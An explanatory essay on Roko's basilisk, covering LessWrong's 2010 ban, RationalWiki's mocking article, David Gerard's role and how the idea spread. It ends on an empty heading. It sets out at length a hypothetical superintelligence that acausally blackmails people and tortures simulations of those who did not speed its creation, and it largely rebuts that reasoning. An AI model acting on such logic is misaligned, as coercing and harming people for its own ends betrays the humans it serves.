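# RationalWiki's article on Roko's basilisk

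## What was Roko's basilisk, and why did RationalWiki write about it?

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not do enough to bring it about. A user called Roko posted it on 23 July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned discussion of it, a ban that lasted until October 2015. For much of that time the main public account was an article on RationalWiki, a wiki whose volunteers rebut pseudoscience and crank ideas, often by mocking them. David Gerard, the editor most closely associated with the article, was a LessWrong regular when he began working on it.

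The "basilisk" in the name is the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. A LessWrong user, jimrandomh, made the comparison in a comment under the original post, with David Langford's story "BLIT" in mind, in which an image kills the people who look at it. Roko's argument similarly was supposed to endanger only those who had come across it. According to the March 2021 version of RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, people at first spoke of "the Forbidden Post", and the present name dates from early 2011.

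### Roko's argument

Roko was writing for readers who already shared a good deal of theory, much of it from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute (SIAI, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a nonprofit that wanted the first superhuman AI to be benign. In 2004 he had proposed that such a machine should pursue what humanity would want if humanity knew more and had thought further, a goal called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Roko asked how an AI with that goal would treat the people who could have helped build it.

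Such an AI would have reason to want to be created early, because more than 150,000 people die every day and it could have saved many of them. Donations to SIAI and similar work might shorten the delay. If fear of punishment would bring in larger donations, an AI that judges actions only by the number of lives saved would have a reason to want people to fear punishment.

An ordinary threat cannot motivate donors, because by the time the AI exists and can punish anyone, they have already given or not given. Punishing them then would use up resources and change nothing, so donors who foresee this have nothing to fear. To get around this problem, Roko used another of Yudkowsky's ideas, timeless decision theory (TDT). Under TDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure.

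The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference this makes. In the version on LessWrong's wiki page about the basilisk, two players who both cooperate get $10 each, and two who both defect get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting therefore pays $5 more if the other player cooperates and $1 more if the other player defects, so causal decision theory, the standard account, recommends it. But if the other player is an exact copy of the first, both will make the same move without communicating, because the same reasoning produces both choices. The only possible results are then $10 each and $1 each, so an agent that follows TDT cooperates.

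Roko saw that a link of this kind might let a future agent threaten someone in the past. In the example on LessWrong's page, Alice lives now and Bob is a program that will run later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. If Alice knows Bob's code exactly and is certain that he will one day exist, she has a reason to pay, even though Bob has never communicated with her. This is acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the victim predicts the blackmailer. It also requires that Bob would really carry out the threat. If Bob follows causal decision theory, he won't, because nothing he does can change what Alice left, and Alice can see this from his code. If he follows TDT, he might, because he treats his decision as also affecting Alice's prediction of him.

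Roko then wrote that a benevolent superintelligence "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" (dangers that could wipe out humanity) but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. The best targets were people who had thought hard about the AI's motives, while people who had never heard of the problem were safe, because nobody can respond to a threat they have not imagined. Giving more out of fear did not make a donor safe, since it showed that the threat worked on them. Roko guessed that the victims might be the less generous half of the people then giving. He called the arrangement unjust, though "oh-so-very utilitarian", and offered it as an objection to CEV.

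The AI could not directly punish donors who died long before it existed, so it would build a simulation of each one and punish that. This would frighten only someone who believes, as Yudkowsky had argued, that an accurate copy of you is you.

The threat was only part of the post, titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Roko had described this burden the day before, writing that people who thought SIAI's work was the most important in the world wanted to give it everything, felt guilty about neglecting their families, and in some cases had partners who threatened to leave over the money. His solution was to buy a lottery ticket. He reasoned that under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky favoured, anyone who buys a ticket wins in some branch of reality. A buyer who had firmly committed in advance to give all the winnings to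 AI research would donate them in that branch, and Roko thought this would count as keeping the donor's side of the bargain in every other branch. He answered "sure" when a commenter asked whether he was actually doing all this.

### The deletion and the ban

Parts of the idea were already circulating. Stuart Armstrong had written about acausal blackmail on LessWrong in March 2010, drawing on what Yudkowsky had told an SIAI workshop. Roko interned at SIAI that summer, according to *Roko's basilisk*, and his post mentioned that somebody there had worried about the scenario "to the point of having terrible nightmares".

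In his reply, Yudkowsky quoted Roko's remark about the nightmares and said that he did not usually talk like this but would make an exception. He then wrote "Listen to me very closely, you idiot", followed by two sentences in capitals. He argued that a superintelligence has a motive to follow through on blackmail only if its victims think about it in sufficient detail, so people should not do so. He said the sensible policy was to accept acausal bargains that benefit both sides and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail, although he admitted that nobody had yet proved this formally within TDT. His reasons for removing the post were that it caused nightmares and that it might give distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail people "dumb enough to think about them in sufficient detail". He doubted that any such person knew the necessary detail and was not sure that he knew it himself.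 An outsider could easily miss that Yudkowsky was treating something similar to Roko's scenario as a possible danger without endorsing the scenario itself.

Within four hours, Yudkowsky had deleted the post and the discussion under it and left a notice in their place. He wrote that the post had done "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", which was reason enough to remove it even if, as he hoped, everything in it was false. He said he would also remove any comment on "the banned topic". Roko then left the forum and deleted his thousands of posts and comments. He came back briefly some months later to say that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas", and put the probability of the harm he had in mind at around 1 in 500.

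Moderators kept removing discussion of the basilisk for years, though not consistently. When the webcomic xkcd alluded to it in November 2014, LessWrong users opened a thread, *Todays xkcd*, in which Yudkowsky restated the policy as "go talk about it somewhere else" but let the thread stand. One participant, V_V, responded to complaints about RationalWiki by saying that Yudkowsky could hardly object to people learning about the basilisk there when he had kept the subject off his own site. Rob Bensinger (2015) largely agreed in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, the post that told users the ban was over. Although he was defending LessWrong, he blamed its moderation for much of the confusion, because users had had little chance to explain what they thought.

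### RationalWiki and David Gerard

RationalWiki opened in May 2007. Its founders had edited Conservapedia, a conservative American alternative to Wikipedia, until a dispute over that site's article on breast cancer. One of them, the physician Peter Lipson, tried to add evidence against a supposed link between the disease and abortion, and Conservapedia's administrators blocked him. The new wiki's declared aims included refuting pseudoscience and documenting "crank ideas", and its contributors often wrote satirically. They had an obvious subject in a forum that taught rationality while many of its members looked forward to superintelligence and to having their bodies frozen for later revival.

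Gerard joined in 2008 and has since made more than 30,000 edits. These figures, and most of what follows about his history, come from a long profile by the blogger TracingWoodgrains, who warns at the start of strong opinions about the matter and long familiarity with it. The profile's quotations from Gerard's posts are good evidence, but its account of his motives is one critic's interpretation.

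Gerard started RationalWiki's page on LessWrong not long after the forum opened. He wrote that most of the articles were "very interesting" and that Yudkowsky was "smart and clueful", but also described a "personality cult" around him. The March 2021 version of the page, *LessWrong*, still mixes praise and criticism, under the headings "The good", "The meh" and "The bad". Its editors praise the forum's essays on bias and Yudkowsky's explanation of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. They write under "The bad" that "the good bits are not original and the original bits are not good."

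In October 2010 Gerard began posting on LessWrong. He wrote in his introduction that being irritated by the site seemed to be good for him, "or productive, anyway". Over the next few years he wrote more than 3,000 comments, nearly all of them civil by TracingWoodgrains' account, and acted as a go-between for LessWrong and RationalWiki. He described LessWrong to RationalWiki's readers as their "teetotalling and disapproving older brother". Yudkowsky sent him detailed criticism of RationalWiki's article on cold fusion, advised him that "the right to mock has to be earned, not stolen", and said that Gerard was a critic of the forum but not a troll.

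David Gerard may have taken part in the original argument, three months before he introduced himself to the forum. Bensinger quotes a comment from Roko's thread by someone he identifies only as "Gerard", who said that threats of torture would bring an angry mob to SIAI's gates and would not raise money.

Shortly after the deletion, Gerard called the affair "a defining moment in the history of LessWrong" and predicted that every history of the site would include it. He had other complaints, including the forum's jargon, its libertarian assumptions and the few posters who kept raising race and IQ, and these grew sharper with time. By early 2014 he found "quite a lot of LW utterly offputting and repellent", and that year he stopped being a regular. TracingWoodgrains connects the change with a bitter dispute among Wikipedia's editors in August 2013. The dispute may explain some of his later hostility,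 but it cannot explain why he took up the basilisk article, which he had been editing since early 2013.

### How the article began

RationalWiki's coverage began a few months after the deletion, when an anonymous editor added a short passage to the wiki's page on LessWrong. The editor described "a idea so horrible" that the forum had to censor it "for our sanity", misspelled Yudkowsky's name, and assured readers, "Yes they really do believe that." According to LessWrong's page, the editor had inferred this belief from Yudkowsky's comments. Over time the passage grew into a separate article.

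It is harder to say how much of that article is Gerard's work. TracingWoodgrains reports that he edited it hundreds of times over the years. That is enough to call him its main maintainer, but it doesn't show that he wrote most of it, because a corrected comma and a new section each count as one edit in a wiki's revision history. On this evidence, it is fair to describe the article as largely shaped by Gerard.

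Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, is sometimes suggested as a co-author of the article. In *Todays xkcd*, he defends it after Yudkowsky called one of its statements about TDT malicious or wilfully ignorant. Kruel answered with quotations from LessWrong's own wiki and from Roko. Defending the article in public does not make him a contributor to it.

RationalWiki's editors explain in *Roko's basilisk* that they created the article because distressed LessWrong readers were emailing them for help with an idea that their own forum refused to discuss. The readers turned to RationalWiki because it had mentioned the basilisk on its LessWrong page and was "about the only place on the Internet" discussing it. A long section of the article addresses such readers directly, with counterarguments and advice on anxiety, and invites anyone still worried to write on the talk page.

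The only evidence for the emails is the editors' own account, but it fits what else is known. Roko had reported one case of nightmares, and Yudkowsky had mentioned harm to several readers in his deletion notice. The deletion had also removed the replies in which LessWrong users rebutted the argument, so a frightened reader would have found very little reassurance on the forum. Gerard's comments from the period suggest that he, at least, was both concerned for these readers and keen to embarrass LessWrong.

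RationalWiki also kept a copy of what Yudkowsky had deleted. The anthropologist Beth Singler cites that copy for the text of Roko's post in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), a study of the basilisk as a form of implicit religion. LessWrong's own wiki page on the basilisk, published in October 2015, also linked to RationalWiki for Roko's original post.

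## What does the article say, and how does it mock LessWrong?

The March 2021 version of *Roko's basilisk* has 96 references, about half of them to posts and comments on LessWrong. The article opens with a summary and an account of how the forum reacted. It then covers the ideas behind the argument, the history of Roko's post and the comparison with Pascal's wager. After that, it gives counterarguments and advice for frightened readers, and it ends with a list of the basilisk's appearances in popular culture.

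The article's wording has changed. In 2015 the introduction described the basilisk as "an argument used" to win people over to certain ideas about superhuman AI, or even to get donations. In the 2021 introduction it merely "resembles a futurist version of Pascal's wager". Other passages lasted longer. The 2021 text still has a summary paragraph that a reader copied into a comment under the blog post *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* (2020) in August 2020. Volunteers may have revised the page again since then.

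### The premises

The editors write that some LessWrong users take the argument seriously. They accept that neither the forum nor Yudkowsky advocates the basilisk "as true", but their main criticism is that both "do advocate almost all of the premises that add up to it".

These premises include adding up gains and losses across many people as numbers, treating a copy of yourself as yourself, and acausal trade, LessWrong's term for bargains between agents that merely predict each other. *Roko's basilisk* traces these ideas to Yudkowsky's essays and usually explains an idea before making fun of it. For instance, it calls the view that a mind could run on other hardware "not unduly strange" and objects only to the further step of caring about the copy exactly as you care about yourself.

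The article introduces timeless decision theory through Newcomb's paradox. Omega, a being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly, offers a player two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and Omega has put $1 million in it only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the player's choice can't change what is already in them. But players who take both nearly always leave with $1,000, while those who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1 million.

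Yudkowsky wanted timeless decision theory (TDT) to take one box in Newcomb's problem. RationalWiki's editors point out that his 120-page paper on TDT contains no finished procedure for making decisions, and conclude that "the theory does not yet exist". *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* also calls TDT "more of an aspiration". The basilisk therefore depends on an AI following a theory that nobody had fully written down.

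### The jokes

Most of the mockery compares LessWrong's ideas to religion. Early on, *Roko's basilisk* suggests mentally replacing "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer", and it continues the comparison for the rest of the page. It says that MIRI's purpose is to make a "friendly local god happen before a bad local god happens", that donors who give too little may be "condemning themselves to Hell", and that Roko lets them escape "for the price of a lottery ticket".

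One of these comparisons also makes a serious point. In a note, the editors point out that many Christian and Muslim theologians have thought that people who never hear of the true religion can be saved, while those who hear of it and reject it go to Hell. Roko's AI likewise spares people who have never thought about it.

The editors call Yudkowsky the forum's "founder and patriarch" and say he "promptly hit the roof" when he read the post. He finally discussed the basilisk at length two and a half years later in a Reddit thread, where he tried to give it an obscene name of his own. The editors attribute this to his "habit of spurious neologism" and complain that he kept calling his opponents' arguments flawed without showing where the flaws were.

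The article mocks the ban as a "worked example of spectacular failure at community management" and says it went about as well as anyone familiar with the internet would expect. It describes a user who protested in December 2010 by threatening to make the end of the world slightly more likely. Every time a moderator censored a post, the user would email right-wing bloggers in the hope of provoking some harmful regulation. Yudkowsky did not give in, which is how he had told everyone to respond to blackmail by a superintelligence, though the article doesn't point this out.

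The article also cites Yudkowsky's own essays against the basilisk. They explain why a story becomes less probable as it gains details, and why it is a mistake to single out one hypothesis for attention without evidence. Citing them makes a forum devoted to clear thinking seem to need reminding of its own lessons. The joke is a little unfair, because the article also says that the deleted comments contained "extensive refutation" of Roko's argument, so at least some users had remembered those lessons.

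Other jokes have less basis. The editors suggest that acausal trade may have seemed reasonable to LessWrong users because many of them like manga such as *Death Note*, whose characters try to outguess one another. Their only evidence about Yudkowsky is an allusion to *Death Note* in his Harry Potter fan fiction. After a long explanation of the AI's motives, they add that "the whole idea could just be really silly." On RationalWiki's companion page, *LessWrong*, they write of the whole affair that "the absurdities involved beggar belief."

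The popular-culture list mixes direct references with loose resemblances. In an episode of the comedy *Silicon Valley*, a programmer works on an AI because he fears what it will do to those who didn't help. Andrew Hickey, a former LessWrong user, set a murder mystery at a conference run by a "Safe Singularity Foundation". The musician Grimes put a character called "Rococo Basilisk" in a 2015 video, and Elon Musk later came across the same pun online, according to The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*. Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* is on the list only because a society in it tortures simulated dead people to make the living behave.

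### Advice for worried readers

The tone changes under the heading "So you're worrying about the Basilisk". The editors tell distressed LessWrong users that others have had the same fear and calmed down, so "the main thing is not to panic". They recommend spending time with reasonable people and talking about something other than LessWrong, "though possibly not" with philosophers. They add that a reader is "a human, made of meat like everyone else", and that unusual ideas can get out of proportion when everyone you know shares them.

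The article also recommends therapy. Therapists, especially at universities, have probably seen scrupulosity before, a form of anxiety in which people obsess over whether they have done wrong. This advice is sensible, since a reader who already thinks the basilisk is rubbish but is still anxious has little to gain from another argument and can get help with the anxiety instead. The blogger behind *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, who thought it wrong to mock people with a likely mental illness, sent them to RationalWiki for refutations.

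The editors keep joking even as they give advice. They remind readers that no decision theory binds a human being, who can always tell Omega to "fuck off and no-box". They compare the AI's simulations to voodoo dolls, which hurt only people who believe in them. A frightened reader might find this reassuring or might feel laughed at. The same page also jokes about people who took the idea seriously.

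### A chain of unlikely conditions

The first counterargument in *Roko's basilisk* is a list of twelve things that the editors say must all be true for the threat to work. For example, the particular AI that Roko described has to come into existence, be able to reconstruct a close copy of you, and have no better use for its resources than torturing that copy.

The probability that several conditions all hold is the product of each one's probability given the earlier ones. If there are ten conditions and each has a probability of 1/10, the result is (1/10)^10, or 1 in 10 billion. At 1/2 each, the result is about 1 in 1,000, and at 9/10 each it is about 35%. So a long list of conditions makes a story improbable only if at least some of them are doubtful.

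The editors also overstate the principle when they conclude that "the more convincing a story is", the less likely it is. An extra detail can never make a story more probable, even when it makes the story more convincing. But evidence makes a story both more convincing and more probable.

Some of the conditions are doubtful. The article argues that the information needed to rebuild someone long dead would no longer exist, and that recovering it would mean reversing entropy, the physical tendency towards disorder. It also asks why an AI would hurry to prevent deaths if it could recreate everyone it was too late to save.

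Owlmirror, a commenter on *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, turned this into a dilemma. If the AI's simulations are accurate, it can restore the dead and has no reason to punish anyone for the delay. If they are inaccurate, it is torturing a stranger with your name. Owlmirror then noticed that Roko could reply that the AI might be able to copy only people who were still alive or whose brains had been preserved. Another possible reply is that Roko's AI also aimed to reduce the risk of human extinction, and if humanity died out before anyone built the AI, nothing could restore the dead.

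Rejecting the idea that a copy of you is you removes the threat only for people who die before the AI arrives, because the AI could punish anyone still alive directly. The article cites the science-fiction writer Charles Stross, who objected that if such an AI came about by repeatedly improving a simpler one, people today could affect it only very indirectly, so punishing them would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother. This is a good argument that the punishment would be unjust, but Roko had already said that. It weakens his argument only to the extent that it shows donations now would make little difference to the AI.

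### Pascal's wager and the opposite AI

Even a probability of 1 in 10 billion may not reassure someone who multiplies it by what is at stake. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should devote themselves to God even if they doubt that God exists, because a Christian life requires only a finite sacrifice, while the possible reward or punishment is infinite. Any chance that God exists is therefore enough. The Conversation also compares this bet with the basilisk, noting that both assume "a vengeful Almighty".

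*Roko's basilisk* says that Roko's AI demands much more than Pascal's wager does, since it wants all your spare money, and offers no reward except being left alone. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* adds that Pascal meant his wager for everyone, whereas Roko's threat covers only people who know about it and accept several unusual ideas.

The most important difference is that the AI's punishment, however long, is finite. Fear gives you a reason to pay only if the expected harm, meaning the probability of punishment times the harm, is greater than the cost of paying. Suppose the probability is 1 in 10 billion. If the punishment is a billion times as bad as paying, the expected harm is a tenth of the cost, and paying isn't worth it. If the punishment is a trillion times as bad, the expected harm is a hundred times the cost.

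Roko used this kind of reasoning himself. When someone in the original thread thought that even one in a billion was too high a probability for his AI, he asked "Why so small?" and added that the gain from reducing the risk of extinction could outweigh such a low probability, because 10^50 lives were at stake. Multiplying 10^50 lives by the 1 in 10 billion chance from the ten conditions still gives an expected 10^40 lives. It would take fifty such conditions to bring the expected number down to one.

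The editors answer that tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes should not dominate a decision, and cite "Pascal's mugging", LessWrong's name for this problem. In the usual version, a stranger promises an astronomically large benefit in return for your wallet. Most people agree you should keep the wallet, but the example does not show what is wrong with multiplying the size of the benefit by its probability.

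Their better reply is the traditional objection to Pascal, that there are many possible gods. A different god might punish people who believed only in the hope of a reward, and a different AI might punish people for helping to create it. The editors give the example of AM, the supercomputer that blames humanity for its tortured existence in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". Yudkowsky had also said in the original thread that one could just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI.

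If the two AIs are equally likely and equally cruel, paying protects you from one exactly as much as it exposes you to the other. The size of the punishment then no longer matters, which is why this reply succeeds where the low probability alone did not. But if the punishment is a trillion times as bad as paying, a difference of more than one in a trillion between the two probabilities can change the decision. The editors write only that nobody has reason to think one AI "much likelier" than the other, which doesn't quite rule out a difference that small.

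A would-be donor needs to know something about which AI is coming. A defender of Roko could say that an AI has a more obvious motive for wanting its creation sped up than for punishing its helpers, but speculation about motives is very weak evidence. Roko himself accepted the many-gods objection in 2020, according to the article.

### Ignoring the threat

The remaining reply, which Yudkowsky had also given Roko, does not depend on the size of the punishment. If you would ignore the threat no matter what, an AI that predicts you correctly has nothing to gain by punishing you. It also cannot frighten you into giving in with a second threat, because you would ignore that too.

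"Ignore" has to mean something close to "always ignore". Suppose a donation is worth 100 units to the AI and punishing someone who refuses uses up 1. Threatening people then benefits the AI on average if slightly more than 1 in 100 give in. *Roko's basilisk* answers that if the AI's simulation of you is too crude to show that you would refuse, it is also too crude to count as you. That works for someone who really would refuse, but an accurate copy of someone undecided would be undecided too.

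*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* has a similar difficulty. The blogger advises readers to commit in advance to not letting the basilisk affect their choices, but has already said that humans have no "airtight way to make commitments". In the LessWrong post *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, the author says the forum seems to agree that this kind of extortion fails on people, but finds the usual reasons "inconclusive".

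However, the AI's threat works only if its victims can tell, before the AI exists, that it would follow through. LessWrong's own wiki page, also called *Roko's basilisk*, says that this kind of blackmail would need a great deal of shared information and trust between the two sides, and that there seems to be none here. Alice could take Bob's threat seriously because she knew his code exactly, but nobody has the code of a future superintelligence.

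This is also the first condition on RationalWiki's list, where the editors compare a person modelling a superintelligence to an ant modelling a human. In a note, they suggest that people actually tell themselves stories made out of their own fears. In support, they quote Yudkowsky, who in 2014 compared the basilisk to the Necronomicon, the forbidden book in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and said that you would need "fairly detailed knowledge of Cthulhu" before the monster tried to eat your soul.

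## How far did the article make the basilisk famous?

RationalWiki did not start the basilisk's spread, and most of the largest increases in its fame had other causes. But while the ban lasted, people who looked up the basilisk were likely to end up on RationalWiki, and some of them repeated what they read there.

### Before the article

The basilisk got its name on LessWrong. On 13 February 2011, seven months into the ban, a user called cousin_it wrote "Roko's basilisk" in a comment on a draft book chapter about ethics and superintelligence, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*. RationalWiki's first passage on the affair had not named the idea.

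Nitasha Tiku wrote an early press report on 25 July 2012, in a story about New York's futurists for the technology news site BetaBeat. RationalWiki's editors cite it as evidence that LessWrong users were still shy of mentioning the basilisk aloud two years after the deletion. If so, Tiku probably heard about it from the people in the story rather than from RationalWiki. LessWrong users discussed the coverage on the forum, and the moderators deleted part of that discussion too. RationalWiki's editors then linked to a copy of the deleted comments.

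The editors also report that Google searches for the name began to rise in late 2012. They rely on Google Trends, which shows relative interest in a search term, so a visible rise from almost nothing might still mean that very few people were searching. Gerard began working on the separate article in early 2013, too late to explain this first rise. The passage on RationalWiki's LessWrong page had been online for about two years by then and may have helped, but nobody has shown that it did.

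Charles Stross then introduced the idea to science-fiction readers with a blog post of 23 February 2013, "Roko's Basilisk wants YOU". He had apparently tweeted about it the day before, because a follower, Jay Rishel, replied that it was like a grown-up version of The Game, which you lose whenever you think about it. Rishel added that he had retweeted Stross to his friends.

Two days after Stross's post, a small blog called Rough Beast published an entry also titled *Roko's basilisk*. It quotes an explanation in which the AI punishes a simulation it has built "by deduction from first principles". RationalWiki's summary contains the same phrase and the same remark that the AI and its victim have no causal interaction. The blogger does not name the quotation's source and mentions only following a link that morning.

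The blogger may have taken the text directly from RationalWiki or through another page, such as Stross's. RationalWiki's editors may also have taken the phrase from whatever the blogger was quoting. Most likely, the editors' wording was already circulating within weeks of Gerard starting work on the article. The blogger was not frightened and cheerfully announced being "on the team".

### An explanation and an archive

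In the same fortnight, a distressed reader sought help on LessWrong, in *Open thread, February 15-28, 2013* (2013). The reader did not know whom to turn to, and asked whether the site had any way of dealing with mental health problems set off by "the forbidden Roko post". One person who answered had missed the original post and had only a general idea of its contents, but offered advice drawn from a bout of depression about the second law of thermodynamics.

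This exchange supports the RationalWiki editors' account of the emails they received, because it shows that such readers existed and that LessWrong had little to offer them. According to LessWrong's own wiki page, RationalWiki remained the main source of information about the affair for several years.

RationalWiki's article also reached people who were just curious. On 15 June 2014, a month before Slate covered the basilisk, someone started a thread about it on the discussion site MetaFilter, titled *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). Most of the opening post closely matches RationalWiki's article, including the statement that some LessWrong users were trying to erase evidence of themselves so that no AI could reconstruct them.

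The commenters were clearly reading the wiki as well. Jonathan Livengood, who tried to work out whether there was an argument to evaluate, complained that "the wiki" never made clear which theory of personal identity it assumed. Another commenter recommended RationalWiki's talk page as "pretty damn funny". A third had thought LessWrong was a low-key forum about cognitive biases and "could not have imagined this". One person objected that judging LessWrong this way was like judging MetaFilter by the ugliest argument in its history.

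The MetaFilter thread is the clearest example of the article spreading the story without help from Slate, but it involved one community, and many of its members already knew the science fiction that the basilisk reminded them of.

RationalWiki also hosted a copy of Roko's thread, a screenshot of Yudkowsky's reply, and copies of some later discussions that LessWrong's moderators had removed. Readers could check summaries against the originals. They could also read the arguments that LessWrong users had made against Roko, which were some of the best evidence in LessWrong's favour.

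Beth Singler's research shows how useful this was. In March 2016 Singler announced a conference paper on the basilisk in a blog post called *dont read this post*, with an abstract that opens with Yudkowsky's deletion notice. The published version, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, cites RationalWiki's screenshot of the reply, its page on LessWrong and the copy of the post, but not RationalWiki's article on the basilisk. For general accounts of the basilisk, it cites LessWrong's wiki page and Slate, so the paper used RationalWiki more for archived material than for interpretation.

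### Slate, Business Insider and xkcd

On 17 July 2014 David Auerbach published an article about the basilisk in the online magazine Slate, headlined "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He wrote that the idea could threaten only people who had committed to timeless decision theory and the other premises, and that at least some LessWrong members had done so.

RationalWiki probably influenced Auerbach's article, but it is hard to say how much. The ban was still in force, so RationalWiki was the obvious place for a journalist to start. Its editors had already been saying that some LessWrong users took the threat seriously. Auerbach agreed, but he could have reached that view independently. He also distinguished between believing that the AI would exist and believing that the idea was dangerous to discuss, which RationalWiki's original passage had not done. RationalWiki's editors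 later borrowed from Auerbach, quoting his remark that he worried less about the basilisk than about people who think they have "transcended conventional morality".

Business Insider followed in August with the moral that readers had "better help the robots make the world a better place". In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Rob Bensinger traces this kind of retelling back to RationalWiki, but he presents the chain of events as his own reconstruction. Business Insider's writer could have relied on Slate's article, which was only weeks old.

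The webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk on 21 November, but only in the text that appears when a reader holds the cursor over the picture. The strip itself is about the AI-box experiment, in which a confined AI tries to persuade a person to let it out. When a Reddit moderator temporarily removed a comment in which Yudkowsky had attacked RationalWiki, the moderator pointed out that the comic "made no mention" of the wiki.

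However, the comic did not explain the basilisk either, so readers had to look it up. In *Todays xkcd*, one LessWrong user said RationalWiki's page seemed to be "pretty solidly on top of google search" and suggested a page saying what the forum's users really thought, which might reach a few of the people searching. Another objected to making thousands of people google a basilisk. The comic was thus sending new readers to RationalWiki, whose editors had done nothing to attract them beyond writing the page. LessWrong did not publish a competing page until the following October.

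### Wikipedia and Sandifer's book

Gerard had been a volunteer administrator on Wikipedia since 2004, and some LessWrong users hold him responsible for the basilisk's inclusion there. The edit history suggests he was less responsible than they claim. Wikipedia does not generally accept other volunteer-written wikis as sources, so Slate's article could justify a section on the basilisk but RationalWiki's could not. The day after Slate published its article, another administrator, Sandstein, added a section on the basilisk to Wikipedia's article about LessWrong. Gerard made his first small changes to that section a day later.

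Gerard worked hard to keep the basilisk prominent, according to a blogger's long profile of him. During 2015, other editors merged the section on it into the general history of the site, and Gerard separated it again. He also fought to keep a statement implying that the subject had been taboo for five years. His opponents wanted to remove it because users had been discussing the subject normally before the ban formally ended. Gerard lost this dispute, waited six months and put the statement back. He also deleted the article's list of related pages and later tried to restore it with RationalWiki as the only entry.

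When other editors objected to the Wikipedia article's emphasis on the basilisk, Gerard asked them for sources that Wikipedia considers reliable. In 2016, for example, an editor wanted to list the subjects that LessWrong users discussed more often, and Gerard replied that the list needed such sources. This was a normal request under Wikipedia's rules, but it greatly favoured the basilisk, because magazines had written about the forum's strangest episode and had little reason to write about its ordinary conversations. A reporter who looked up LessWrong on Wikipedia would then find a separate section on the basilisk, and might well mention it in the next article.

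Gerard's critics think he had a grudge and used the rules to get his way. A defender could say that an encyclopedia should report what a site is known for, and that by late 2014 LessWrong was known for the basilisk. Both may be right. But Gerard had helped make LessWrong known for the basilisk and was the main editor of a mocking article about it, which is a good reason to leave such disputes to somebody else. He also brought the basilisk into other arguments. In a dispute over effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, he told Wikipedia's editors that its supporters kept recommending that people give all their money to avert Roko's basilisk.

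Wikipedia's editors were less sure that the basilisk deserved its own article, and after a deletion debate in 2021 they replaced the article with a redirect. The article later returned and appeared on Wikipedia's main page in November 2022. It draws most heavily on LessWrong's wiki page and Slate, so by then a reader could learn about the basilisk from Wikipedia without depending much on RationalWiki.

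RationalWiki is linked much more directly to Elizabeth Sandifer's *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a collection of essays. The title essay discusses Yudkowsky alongside Curtis Yarvin and Nick Land, two writers associated with the anti-democratic movement called neoreaction. Sandifer cites RationalWiki's basilisk article and thanks Gerard, an old friend from Wikipedia, for pointing her to sources. When Gerard publicised the book's crowdfunding campaign in May 2016, he said he had spent six months "researching, editing, copyediting and helping with the publicity".

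The book therefore shows that the article had influence in print, but not that it persuaded an independent writer. It also came out two years after Slate and xkcd covered the basilisk. Gerard later cited a review of the book in Wikipedia's LessWrong article to support a passage about neoreaction.

### The ban, the headline and the story itself

RationalWiki's and LessWrong's editors agree that the ban made the basilisk famous. Both mention the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information draws more attention to it. Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong user, gave the same explanation, writing that the topic had been "hurriedly hidden away" and "thus a legend was born." The moderators later removed his comment.

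There is good evidence that the ban helped make the basilisk famous. RationalWiki's first passage on the subject was about the censorship and said almost nothing about Roko's argument. Its editors also point out that LessWrong users often posted far-fetched extrapolations of the forum's ideas, which other users nearly always voted down and forgot. Without the ban, Roko's post might well have been forgotten too.

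RationalWiki was one of the main ways in which LessWrong's ban on discussing the basilisk drew attention to it. Searches for the basilisk did not rise noticeably until more than two years after the ban. Forum moderators delete things every day without making them famous. A ban backfires only if somebody outside the forum notices it and keeps talking about it, as RationalWiki's editors did. The Streisand effect is therefore a poor argument against RationalWiki's influence. The ban still mattered, because the editors could not have made just any odd LessWrong post famous.

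There is a strong case that Slate's headline caused the wider fame that followed. It led to the Wikipedia section within a day and gave later writers a respectable publication to cite. But Stross's post and the MetaFilter thread came earlier, so the headline can't explain them.

The story is also fun to pass on. Rishel compared it to The Game, and LessWrong's wiki page compares it to creepypasta, the horror stories that people copy around the internet, and to the prank of sending friends a supposedly harmful link. The horror blog The Ghost in My Machine (2017) retells it as a secret file about a "subject" that nobody should discuss or think about, then tells readers it is already too late for them. The blog's list of resources includes Slate, RationalWiki and LessWrong's wiki, so RationalWiki was one of several documented sources for this retelling.

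This appeal helps explain why each new audience repeated Roko's argument, but not why the basilisk became famous when it did, because the argument had the same appeal from the day he posted it. RationalWiki may have had more effect on how people used the story than on its fame. By 2020 the basilisk was "basically a meme used to mock" LessWrong or tech geeks in general, according to *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*. RationalWiki's editors had been using it to mock LessWrong for longer than almost anyone.

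### Fame after the ban

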